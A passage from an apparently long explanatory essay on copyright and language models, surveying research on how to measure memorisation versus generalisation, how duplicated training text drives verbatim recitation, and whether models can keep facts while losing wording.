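Suppose only one training text reports the closure of the Calder Street bridge, and a model trained without that text would guess the details once in a million tries. With $\varepsilon$ at 5, and again ignoring $\delta$, a model trained with the text could give them at most about once in 6,700 tries. If a hundred newspapers had reported the closure in their own words, the model could learn it, because the limit applies to each item separately and a golden dataset may repeat facts. The method therefore lets a model learn what many independent sources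 share and holds back what appears in only one. This works fairly well for themes, techniques and general knowledge, but badly for a fact with a single source, which anyone may copy under *Feist*.

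## Measuring what a model has memorised and what it has generalised

Differential privacy sets a limit, before training starts, on what a model can retain. Most existing models were trained without such a limit, so anyone who wants to know what they memorised has to measure it afterwards. The available measures can give opposite results for the same passage, and none was designed to find protected expression.

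### Asking the model to continue

The standard test splits a training text into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each. The tester gives the model the prefix and counts the text as extracted if the model produces the exact suffix. Testers normally use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, so the model always gives the same answer and one run is enough.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) showed in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that a single run can miss memorised text. They gave the open model Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training text. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, reproduced the next 36 tokens but missed the 37th, which was only the second most likely, and the output did not return to the training text. They then used sampling, which picks each token at random in proportion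 to its probability, here from the 40 most likely. This gave a 16.2% chance of producing the whole continuation, so a user would need about six tries on average.

The greedy test can also make a passage look easier to extract than it is. Suppose a model gives every correct token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding will always print the passage, because no other token can be more probable. Many commercial models use sampling instead, which would print it only about 0.5% of the time. Suppose instead that the model gives 49 of the tokens a probability of 0.99 and the remaining token 0.4, while a wrong token at that position gets 0.5. Greedy decoding will never print this passage, although sampling would print it about 24% of the time.

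### Measuring the probability

Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability itself. The tester runs the model over the whole passage once and multiplies together the probabilities of the correct suffix tokens. For the passage with 0.9 per token, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

$$1-(1-0.9^{50})^{100} \approx 0.40$$

Small changes in the probability per token greatly change how often the model reproduces the passage. At 0.87 it does so about once in a thousand tries, and at 0.95 about once in thirteen.

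*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the calculation to diffusion models, which fill in a text over several steps rather than writing it from left to right. It multiplies together the probabilities of the correct tokens, each taken at the step where the model fills in that token.

Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no limit on how high a probability is acceptable, because the limit depends on the text. A thief can check whether a credit card number works, so one success in many tries may do harm. For a novel, a tester might tolerate more failed attempts before calling a passage extractable.

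### Two hundred books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to whole books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. The paper's first version covered 50 books and 17 models, and the revised version covers 200 books and 14 models. They drew half of the 200 at random from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. The other half, which they chose themselves, includes bestsellers, obscure titles and books by the writers who sued Meta in *Kadrey*.

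The researchers tested each book in passages of 100 tokens, starting a new passage every ten characters, which took about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby*. In each test, they gave the model the first half of the passage (the prefix) and counted the second half (the suffix) as extracted if the model's probability of generating it was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its text that lies inside at least one extracted suffix. They also calculated coverage at stricter thresholds.

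Average memorisation rates hide large differences between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table compares two books that were in the training data of all three models. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the plaintiffs in *Kadrey*.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, suffix probability at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
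|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Even Llama 3.1 70B had coverage below 2% for most of the 200 books, but its coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49%, compared with 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B, which are about the same size. Newer Llama models generally memorised more than older ones of similar size. Cooper and colleagues conclude that memorisation claims are a poor fit for class actions, in which all the plaintiffs must share the same basic facts. The variation also means that a developer can't test a few books and assume that the model has memorised the rest to the same extent.

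To check that the high scores reflected memorisation, they ran the same test on four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1 was trained. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no suffix in one of these books, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, reached even a trillionth of the 0.1% threshold. They also tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. From Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it produced only widely quoted passages, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

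The method is more likely to miss memorised text than to wrongly identify text as memorised. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. A low score therefore means only that the tester found little memorised text with those prompts.

### With and without the text

Testing unseen books gives a rough idea of what a model would do if it had never trained on a text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turn that comparison into a definition. For a document $x$, they compare models whose training sets $S$ included it with models whose training sets left it out:

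$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(x)]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many models.

"Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models" used 400 small models for each of three datasets, each trained on a random quarter of the documents, because retraining a model for every document would be impractical. For any document, about 100 models had seen it and 300 had not. One news item printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that the models trained on it correctly predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than the others did. A report about a suspended student scored 0.28. Two nearly identical notices about stock options scored below 0.04, because models that had not seen them had learned the template from other copies.

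This is the most direct evidence that a particular document changed a model's behaviour, but it can miss memorisation that matters for copyright. If hundreds of websites quote a novel, removing one copy makes little difference, so the novel may score low even though the model can recite it. Cohen's clean-room test avoids this problem by removing everything derived from the work. A high score doesn't mean anyone could extract the document. In the news experiment, the models correctly predicted fewer than half the tokens even in their own training text, which is far too few to recite it.

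Four hundred training runs are also infeasible for a large commercial model. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) proposes a substitute that needs only the finished model. The metric compares how likely a suffix is after its own prefix with how likely it is after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because the name is a common placeholder, in which case the name would be fairly likely after other prefixes too. The words about grief and weevils, by contrast, should be likely only after the start of the sentence about Ida.

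In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have labelled memorised failed this test. They checked the method against counterfactual memorisation on only 50 examples in a small model, where the two scores had a correlation of 0.71. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the conclusion that simple tests can count a good deal of ordinary language as memorised. The correction should make little difference to Cooper and colleagues' results, because a model is extremely unlikely to produce 50 tokens of a particular novel after a random prefix.

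### Counting memorisation in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation by compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits a computer needs to store that text with the model's help. They compare the trained model, $\hat\theta$, with a reference model, $\theta$, that stands for general knowledge of the language. If $H$ is the number of bits needed, the *unintended memorisation* of a text is

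$$H(x \mid \theta) - H(x \mid \theta, \hat\theta)$$

One measure of memorisation is how many fewer bits it takes to encode a text with both the trained model and a reference model than with the reference model alone. The saving that general knowledge already provides counts as generalisation.

The sentence about Ida takes about 260 bits to encode from scratch, at Scheffler and colleagues' 11.8 bits per word. Suppose it takes 120 bits with the reference model and 20 with the trained model. The 140 bits saved with the reference model are generalisation, and the further 100 saved with the trained model are unintended memorisation.

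Near access-freeness uses a similar comparison, but with a model trained without the work. For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues use a reference model trained on a larger collection that includes the test text. If the reference model has also memorised a novel, their method counts that memorisation as generalisation. A developer concerned about copyright would need a reference model trained without the novel.

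They also estimated how much a model can memorise in total. They trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters (weights), on random tokens, which have no pattern to generalise. Memorisation rose with dataset size and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with twice as many bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. The figure depends on the set-up, though. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method using random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter.

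Even at the higher figure, a large model can't store everything it trains on, but it may still have ample room for a particular book. If 3.6 bits per parameter held at that scale, a model with 70 billion parameters could store about 250 billion bits. The first *Harry Potter* book has roughly 77,000 words. At 11.8 bits per word, the whole book would take up less than a million bits, or about 1/280,000 of the model's capacity.

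Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text that they had carefully deduplicated. As the training sets grew, the rate of extraction from training text fell until it matched the rate for text the models had never seen. They concluded that generalisation explained all the remaining extraction. This is consistent with the memorisation of *1984*, because their result concerns average passages in deduplicated data, while parts of a famous book are likely to appear in many places.

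The same experiments show why proof that a model was trained on a text isn't proof that it memorised the text. Membership inference is a way of using a model's predictions to judge whether a text was in its training data. In some of the experiments it worked almost perfectly, even though the team could extract no training text from the model. The team predicts that membership inference will do no better than guessing on the average text in today's much larger training sets.

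### Recited, reconstructed and recollected

A model can reproduce a passage for different reasons. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) took 64-token passages that Pythia models had completed exactly after seeing the first 32 tokens, and divided them into three groups.

- *Recited* passages have at least six copies in the training data. Many come from software licences, religious services and website boilerplate.
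- *Reconstructed* passages follow a simple pattern, such as a repeated phrase or a rising series of numbers. A model could complete one without ever having seen it.
- *Recollected* passages fit neither description, so the model reproduced them after seeing few copies.

Recited passages made up most of the total at every model size. The recollected share grew from 4.49% in the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 11.34% in the largest (12 billion). Larger models are therefore more likely to retain a text that might appear only once, like Mr Hollis's letter.

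The sorting rules are rough. Many recollected passages are legal or religious texts that differ slightly from common versions, so the model may have learned them mostly from near copies. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) tested other groupings, including some with a separate class for guesses. A developer can't use any of the three labels to decide whether reproduction is acceptable, because a software licence and a much-quoted page of a novel would both count as recited.

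### Five words or fifty tokens

In 2026 researchers argued publicly over how long a match must be to count as evidence of memorisation. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) measured how much of 81 copyrighted books three commercial models could reproduce in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. Their main score is the share of a book's words that fall inside a matching run of at least five words. They generated 100 outputs for every excerpt of 300 to 500 words and pooled the matches. The highest scores were between 85% and 90%.

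Cooper replied that the procedure was invalid, because a five-word match can easily occur by chance and the accepted minimum is 50 tokens. Pooling makes this problem worse, because a hundred outputs per excerpt add up to about a hundred times the length of the book, and a phrase that matches once counts everywhere it occurs in the book. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the score was between 20% and 51% even though no single output shared more than 20 consecutive words with its excerpt.

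The prompts also contained plot summaries, which could supply some of the matching words. Liu and colleagues discounted any run of five words that appeared in the prompt, but this doesn't exclude matches that a model produces by rearranging the summary's names and events. Cooper wanted them to run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, where any match would be a false positive.

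The revised paper breaks the scores down by match length. In the larger of its two main experiments, the average score was 48.5%. Matches of five to nine words accounted for 76.6% of the covered text, and runs of 50 words or more for only 5.6%, which is less than 3% of the average book. Liu and colleagues cite the 5.6% as evidence that the coverage doesn't come from short generic matches, but the breakdown supports Cooper's criticism of the average scores. It also shows that some books are heavily memorised. Runs of 50 words or more in GPT-4o's outputs covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, which chance can't explain.

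The revision also adds two control comparisons. Comparing pairs of unrelated books gave an average score of 0.9%, and comparing a book with outputs that a model had written for an unrelated book gave 11.1%. Both are far below 48.5%, but Cooper asked for a different control. A summary of the tested book supplies its names and events, which an output about a different book is unlikely to share. The true rate of false matches could therefore be well above 11%. For now, the long runs, unlike the pooled scores, are good evidence of memorisation.

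### Copying without the words

All of these measures compare wording, so they miss non-literal copying, such as a close retelling of Ida's story. *COPYBENCH* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) measures both literal and non-literal copying.

In the test for literal copying, each model received 200 words from one of 16 novels, and its output was compared with the next 50 words. The comparison used ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between. A score above 0.8 out of 1 counted as copying.

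The test for non-literal copying used 118 novels that have CliffsNotes study guides. GPT-4 picked out about twenty important events from each guide's summary. The model under test was then given a story opening based on one of these events and had to write an original story from it. A smaller model checked which of the novel's events appeared. A story counted as copying events if it contained more than five of them, and as copying characters if it named more than three of the novel's characters who weren't in the prompt. Separate questions tested each model's recall of facts from 16 novels.

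| Model | Literal copying | Copying events | Copying characters | Fact recall (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 18.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 40.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 36.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 41.9 |

Literal copying fell by four-fifths from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but both kinds of non-literal copying more than doubled. A developer who measured only literal copying would have seen an improvement. Chen and colleagues also tested a filter that stops a model from completing a phrase found in the protected books. It cut Llama 3 70B's rate of literal copying from 10.5% to 0.6%, but the model's rate of copying events rose slightly, from 6.9% to 7.2%.

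The non-literal scores are cruder than the literal ones. People who checked a sample of stories confirmed only 68% of the events that the smaller model had marked as present. The character score depends entirely on names, so it would miss a detailed copy of Ida who had been renamed Edith. The event score treats a stock scene the same as a distinctive one. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing legal conclusions from the results, which are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how many stories infringe.

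### Protected and unprotected text score alike

A model that recites the software licence gets the same extraction score as one that recites a page of the novel, although a specification would require the first and forbid the second. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* gives a similar example with pictures. Gemini and ChatGPT will both produce a *Mona Lisa* on request, and the article presumes their developers allow this because the painting is out of copyright. Book coverage scores also mix the two kinds of text, since they include copyright notices and quotations from the Bible.

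Subtracting what a model would have known anyway doesn't solve this. A model that never saw the news report couldn't predict the details of the bridge closure, so counterfactual memorisation and Morris and colleagues' measure would both count those details as memorised, along with any of the reporter's wording. A tester could supply the facts first and score only the wording, as with measures of how common a phrase is, but someone would still have to list the facts.

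## How repetition decides what is reproduced

Extraction scores rise with the number of copies of a text that the model trained on, whether the text is a software licence or a novel. Training on a copy of a passage makes each of its tokens a little more probable. Training on other text then changes the weights in other ways, and much of the gain from a single copy fades. Each further copy renews the gain, and the small gains for each token multiply over the whole passage. Facts are repeated too, but usually in different words, so no single sentence is reinforced every time.

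A small share of web text recurs a very large number of times and the rest hardly at all, according to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023). Its example of a much-repeated text is Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech.

### Early results

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, searched four standard datasets for repeated text. In C4, a large collection of web pages, one 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times, even though C4's makers had already tried to remove duplicates.

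The team then trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each. The first used the original C4, the second a version without near-identical documents, and the third a version without repeated strings of 50 tokens or more. Each model wrote 100,000 samples with no prompt. After one pass through the training data, 1.9% of the first model's tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from C4, compared with 0.19% for the second and 0.14% for the third. Removing the duplicates didn't make the models worse at predicting new text, and sometimes made them better.

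Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that, on average, models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. A program that picked training passages at random would print the first only ten times as often. Cutting the number of copies from ten to one therefore reduces how often a model generates a sequence by far more than tenfold.

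Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, separated three influences on memorization. They tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters on passages from the Pile, the models' 825-gigabyte training dataset. They used the standard extraction test, which checks whether the model reproduces 50 tokens exactly under greedy decoding.

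- *Model size.* Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the extractable share by about 19 percentage points.
- *Repetition.* The share rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies, across passages that appeared between 2 and 900 times.
- *Prompt length.* With 50 tokens of the original as a prompt, the largest model completed 33% of the passages. With 450 tokens it completed 65%.

These percentages come from a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text. From a random sample, Carlini and colleagues estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile. They also checked that the models weren't just guessing predictable text. A GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40% of the passages in the first sample, while a GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on other data, completed about 6%.

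The number of copies doesn't fully determine what a model reproduces. The largest model failed to complete some passages that appeared thousands of times, often because of a trivial difference in characters, and it completed some rare passages that were easy to guess. When Carlini and colleagues tested the models from Lee's group, removing repeated strings cut memorisation from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, but it no longer helped above about 100 copies. They suspect that any deduplication method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes misses some copies, and that enough copies of a very common text remain for the model to memorise it.

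### The Hubble experiment

In ordinary training data, a much-repeated text may also be simple, famous or similar to other texts, so it is hard to tell whether repetition or one of these other traits caused a model to memorise it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing at random how many copies of each passage to insert. They trained models in pairs, one on already deduplicated web text alone and the other on the same text plus the inserted passages, each appearing 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They held back further passages for comparison.

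The inserted material included extracts from books and Wikipedia, invented biographies, chat logs and test questions. To keep the counts accurate, the team deleted 7,540 web documents that overlapped with this material. The eight main models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The insertions, including all copies, made up only 0.08% of the smaller dataset and 0.016% of the larger.

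The table shows how well a simple test could recognise inserted passages from little-read books, using only the probability the model gave them. The score is the chance that the test ranks a random inserted passage as more familiar than a random passage the model never saw, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies inserted | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
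|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The larger model needed only 16 copies to reach the score that the smaller one reached with 64. Recognising a passage is easier than extracting it. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, 4 copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to affect the model's probabilities, but repetition began to affect exact reproduction only at 16 copies.

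The same number of copies had less effect in the larger dataset on nearly every test. A passage copied 256 times appears about once every 390 million tokens in the smaller dataset and about once every 2 billion in the larger. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive text by training on more data. This should work for a private letter, which stays at one copy however much web text a developer adds. It is less promising for a bestseller, because more web pages will bring more quotations and pirated copies.

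**Timing.** Six models with 1 billion parameters saw the insertions only during one half or one quarter of training. The finished model had not memorised the copies when they all came in the first quarter, but it memorised more when they all came in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), describes the usual explanation, which is that updates from later data overwrite what the model learned earlier.

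Wei and colleagues suggest putting sensitive data early in training. However, developers often save their best text for the end, as Meta did with Llama 3, and good protected prose is a natural candidate for that final stage. A model may also forget facts that appear only early in training, along with the wording.

The team compared extracts from Project Gutenberg books downloaded more than 5,000 times with extracts from books downloaded fewer than 100 times. They expected the popular books to be easier to memorise because other web pages discuss them. The 1-billion-parameter models showed no noticeable difference, and the 8-billion-parameter models showed only a slight one. Both groups had the same number of copies, and the team had removed overlapping web pages, so fame by itself seems to matter little. Famous books are at risk mainly because people copy them often.

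Two further models were trained on many paraphrases of each invented biography, written by GPT-4.1 mini, instead of identical copies. The testers then asked the models to pick a missing detail, such as a person's university, from a list. When given the rest of the biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on identical copies answered with 100% accuracy, and the one trained on paraphrases with 89%. When given only the person's name, the paraphrase model did better on the most repeated biographies, having learned the facts in a form less tied to one text.

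A developer wants this result for the news report about the Calder Street bridge, but Mr Hollis wants the opposite for his diagnosis. The result did not always hold. The smaller paraphrase model could not produce the biographical details, and neither model could answer test questions after training on reworded versions of them.

A separate test paired sentences that had appeared in training with paraphrases that had not. Models began to favor the wording they were trained on after as few as four copies. Repetition can therefore make a model favor one author's wording well before the model can reproduce it.

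### Near-duplicates

Exact deduplication looks for identical strings, usually of at least 50 tokens. Much repeated text on the web isn't quite identical. Lee and colleagues found two copies of a news story that differed only in their openings, one starting "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other "(AP)". They also found flight advertisements that differed only in the cities, dates and number of flights. If the changes come every few dozen words, no identical run is long enough for the filter to find.

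Their second method therefore compares whole documents. It breaks each one into overlapping runs of five tokens and estimates what share of the runs the two documents have in common:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of runs. When the overlap looks high enough, a slower check measures how much editing would turn one document into the other. The method found one group of 250,933 similar documents in C4. But it compares entire documents, so it can miss a page of a novel copied into a long blog post.

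*Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) tested whether near-duplicates add to memorisation. It studied copyright traps, unique passages that authors hide in their work to find out later whether a model trained on it. A trap needs many copies, but exact deduplication would delete them.

The team put ten versions of a 100-token trap into each of 100 books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. On the same scale as the Hubble table, ten identical copies scored 0.90 and a single copy 0.59. Changing four tokens in each extra copy lowered the score only to 0.87, and changing 32 still left it at 0.68. Four evenly spaced changes were enough to get past a filter that looks for identical runs of 50 tokens.

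Such variants are common in ordinary data. In the Pile, almost 30% of the repeated sequences that Shilov and colleagues examined had at least one near-duplicate with no more than four changed tokens. For 10%, there were as many near-duplicates as exact copies, so counting only exact copies would miss half the total. Different editions of a novel, or scans with a few misread letters, could also produce near-duplicates.

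Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) reports the later results, published in *Nature Communications*. A copy with 10% of its text changed had 60 to 80% of the effect of an exact copy, and even a copy with half its text changed had some effect. Shilov and de Montjoye also found that memorisation depends mainly on shared wording rather than shared meaning, so a hundred independent reports of the bridge closure would do little to teach a model the exact sentences of any one of them.

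This also makes it hard to prove that a text is absent from the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* criticises definitions that count a text as present only if it shares an exact run of words with the dataset. A developer could delete every match for a passage and still train a model that completes it.

### Extra weight in Pythia

Developers also repeat text on purpose. The Pile includes sources its creators considered high-quality, such as Wikipedia, up to three times so that models learn more from them. The *New York Times* alleges that its articles received similar treatment. Three of the Hubble researchers had earlier examined this practice in the open model Pythia, as part of their proposal for a "fair learning" standard.

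The Pile's creators assigned documents at random to a training set or a test set, and Wei and colleagues used this split to study memorisation. Training included each Wikipedia article in the training set three times and none from the test set. Any average difference in memorisation between the two groups should therefore come from the training. The researchers compared up to 1,000 documents per source in each group, using a model with about 7 billion parameters. They measured the probability the model assigned to the text, especially to the least likely tokens, and how often it predicted the next ten tokens correctly.

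The differences were small compared with the normal variation between sources, and Wei and colleagues concluded that the extra weight had almost no effect on how much the model memorised a given document. That training decision was fair by their definition. The result fits the Hubble table, where one or four copies barely changed the score.

This result doesn't show that every use of extra weight is safe. It compared some copies with none, so it can't isolate the effect of going from one copy to three, and an average over documents may hide a few that the model memorised well. Extra weight also multiplies the copies already in the dataset. Three passes over an article that appears once make three copies, but if the dataset contains 50 reposts of it, three passes make 150, which is in the range where Hubble's larger model recognised passages almost perfectly.

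A second analysis estimated the effect of leaving out a whole source. It predicted little change for most of the Pile's 22 sources, because the others contained similar text. The main exceptions were FreeLaw, a collection of court documents, and the biomedical articles in PubMed Central. These predictions rest on a correlation across only 22 data points, so they are more useful for suggesting experiments than for deciding a lawsuit.

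### Fame and legal status

A language model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated often in its training data, but repetition does not reduce a text's copyright protection. Frequently repeated text can include lines from a novel, verses of the King James Bible and software licences. Carlini and colleagues found that even their smallest model had memorised open-source licences. Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech is as easy to find online as many old texts in the public domain, but it is still in copyright.

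The amount a model reproduces can vary just as widely between protected novels, as it did between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* in Llama 3.1 70B. The problem also affects commercial models, not just open ones. *Autocomplete*, from heise online, describes research in which the right prompts got Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 to reproduce large parts of the first Harry Potter book.

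In *The Fallacy of Compression*, Sag argues against comparing a model to an MP3 file. An MP3 encoder discards the same kinds of information from every song, whereas a model keeps some works nearly whole and loses the wording of others. Sag adds that nobody can predict which works a model will retain verbatim, beyond generalities such as the effect of multiple copies. Hubble makes such predictions somewhat easier, but only for a developer who can count the copies, including inexact ones.

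Authors have little control over whether a model recites their books. A model is more likely to recite a novel that fans and pirates have reposted than one that nobody quotes.

### Deduplication as part of a specification

Deduplication takes little compute and reduces recitation without making the model less capable overall. It also partly matches copyright's distinction between facts and their wording. A filter for repeated wording removes the extra copies of a newspaper article that appears on many sites, but it keeps separate reports of the bridge closure that newspapers wrote in their own words, so the model can still learn the fact from all of them.

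But the filter has no information about who owns a text or why someone might need it. It removes extra copies of both the novel and the software licence, although a programmer needs the licence word for word. Lee and colleagues note that some tasks require memorisation. They also warn that a credit line often repeats across documents while the material around it varies. Deleting the repeated string could then remove only the credit, and the model would learn the content but not whose it was.

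Deduplication normally leaves one copy of each text, but even one copy of the medical letter is too many. Lee and colleagues say that medical records should never be in training data.

A developer could instead set the number of copies according to each text's label.

| Sample text | Likely copies on the web | Copies to train on |
|---|---|---|
| News report | Some reposts and many independent reports | One of each distinct report |
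| Novel passage | Few if the book is obscure, many if it is famous | At most one, counting quotations and near-duplicates |
| Software licence | Thousands | Many, all of the correct version |
| Medical letter | One, if it has leaked | None |

No study has yet established safe numbers for the second and third rows. The effect of a given count depends on the sizes of the model and dataset and on when the copies appear, so the developer would still have to test the finished model. A filter that limits copies of a novel would also let through hundreds of plot summaries, each in its own words, and the model could learn from them the characters and plot that thick copyright protection covers.

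## Whether a model can keep the ideas and lose the wording

Training on fewer copies of a novel makes a model less likely to recite it. The copyright specification depends on whether the model can still learn everything else from the novel. If knowledge and wording are inseparable, a developer who removes the wording also loses some of the knowledge.

Up to now, "generalisation" has covered both patterns and facts, but here the difference matters. A model might keep three things from a text.

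- *A general pattern* holds across many texts, such as the habit of giving a news event first and its cause second.
- *A specific fact* concerns one particular thing, such as the closure of the Calder Street bridge. People can state it in many ways.
- *An exact wording* is one particular run of words.

### Why accurate learning can require memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, starts from the long tail of real data, which contain a few common kinds of example and many rare ones. Suppose a program learns to name birds from 1,000 labelled photographs, and two species appear once each. One will make up a thousandth of the photographs the program is later given, and the other a millionth. Memorising the first label adds 0.1 percentage points to the program's accuracy, and memorising the second adds almost nothing. But a single photograph doesn't show how common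 its species is, so the program has to memorise both labels to be sure of getting the useful one.

These small gains add up. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 kinds of item and 50,000 training examples, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are the only one of their kind. Getting one of these wrong adds at least 0.47/50,000 to the program's expected error rate, so getting them all wrong would add about 8 percentage points. With ten possible labels, guessing is right a tenth of the time, which reduces the loss to about 7 points. The best possible program would have an error rate of about 15%, so not memorising raises the error by nearly half.

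The long-tail argument applies only to labels, and only where the program can't work out a rare example's label from the other examples. The program has to remember the fact that a certain bird is a hoopoe, but it doesn't have to store the photograph, which a photographer could own. The argument is therefore compatible with a rule to keep facts and discard expression.

A second result is harder to reconcile with that rule. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes tasks in which any sufficiently accurate program must keep nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including irrelevant details. In one task, each example is a long string of zeros and ones. Strings in the same group share the same digits at a few fixed positions, and the rest are random. The program sees one example from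 each group and must later match new strings to their groups. Only the fixed positions help, but one example doesn't show which positions are fixed, so the program has to keep almost the whole string.

Another of their tasks resembles language modelling. Each source has a hidden string of $d$ random digits. The program sees the beginning of the string, up to a random point, and must later predict the digit that follows a different beginning. In the simplest version, with one source and no errors in the digits, the program must retain at least

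$$\frac{d+1}{2}\,\bigl(1-h(2\epsilon)\bigr)$$

bits of information about its example. Here $\epsilon$ is how far the program's error rate may exceed the best possible one, and $h(p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. If $d$ is 999, the example averages 500 bits, and a program within one percentage point of the best error rate must keep about 430 of them.

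Brown and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on artificial data of the first kind and attacked them. When an example was the only one from its group, they recovered more than 97% of its digits on average.

### What the theorems leave open

The content of a string of random digits is the same as its wording, so the theorem can't show whether a program could keep one without the other. Haviv and colleagues see this gap in all such theorems, which don't show whether the retained information is expression. They add that the Brown result is conditional, because only someone who already knows a good deal about how the data arose could recover the examples.

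The proofs also assume that the groups are unrelated, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language. They expect weaker versions of the results to hold without this assumption. The program needs to memorise less when it has several examples from a group, because it can identify which digits vary and drop them. Similarly, a second report of the bridge closure in different words would let a model distinguish the facts in the first report from the reporter's phrasing. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) also finds memorisation necessary in settings with a single relevant example.

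Both theorems measure accuracy by a fixed score. If the score rewards a model for predicting a novelist's next word, an accurate model will keep the novelist's exact wording because it helps with the prediction. But a developer whose specification forbids reciting novels doesn't want that accuracy and can give it up.

The long-tail argument also doesn't apply to most of the texts that models recite, because these recur often in the training data, as Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) point out in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. Rare examples may well be worth keeping, and *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can combine them in new ways. This supports retaining a fact reported only once but gives little reason to retain the text of a bestseller.

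### Facts in one wording and in several

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a model that has learned a text word for word can also answer questions about its content. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography stating their birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small language models from scratch on the biographies alone, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested the models with questions about the other half, which the models could answer only by using what they had learned from those people's biographies.

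| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts always in the same order | 9.7% |
| Five in different wordings, in the same order | 41% |
| Five in the same wording, in shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five in different wordings and shuffled orders | 96.6% |

Given the text of a training biography up to a fact, the model in the first row predicted the fact's first token more than 99% of the time, yet it could rarely answer a question about that fact. A larger model and 1,350 passes through the data didn't solve the problem. The main exception was birth dates, which always came straight after the person's name. It got those right 33% of the time.

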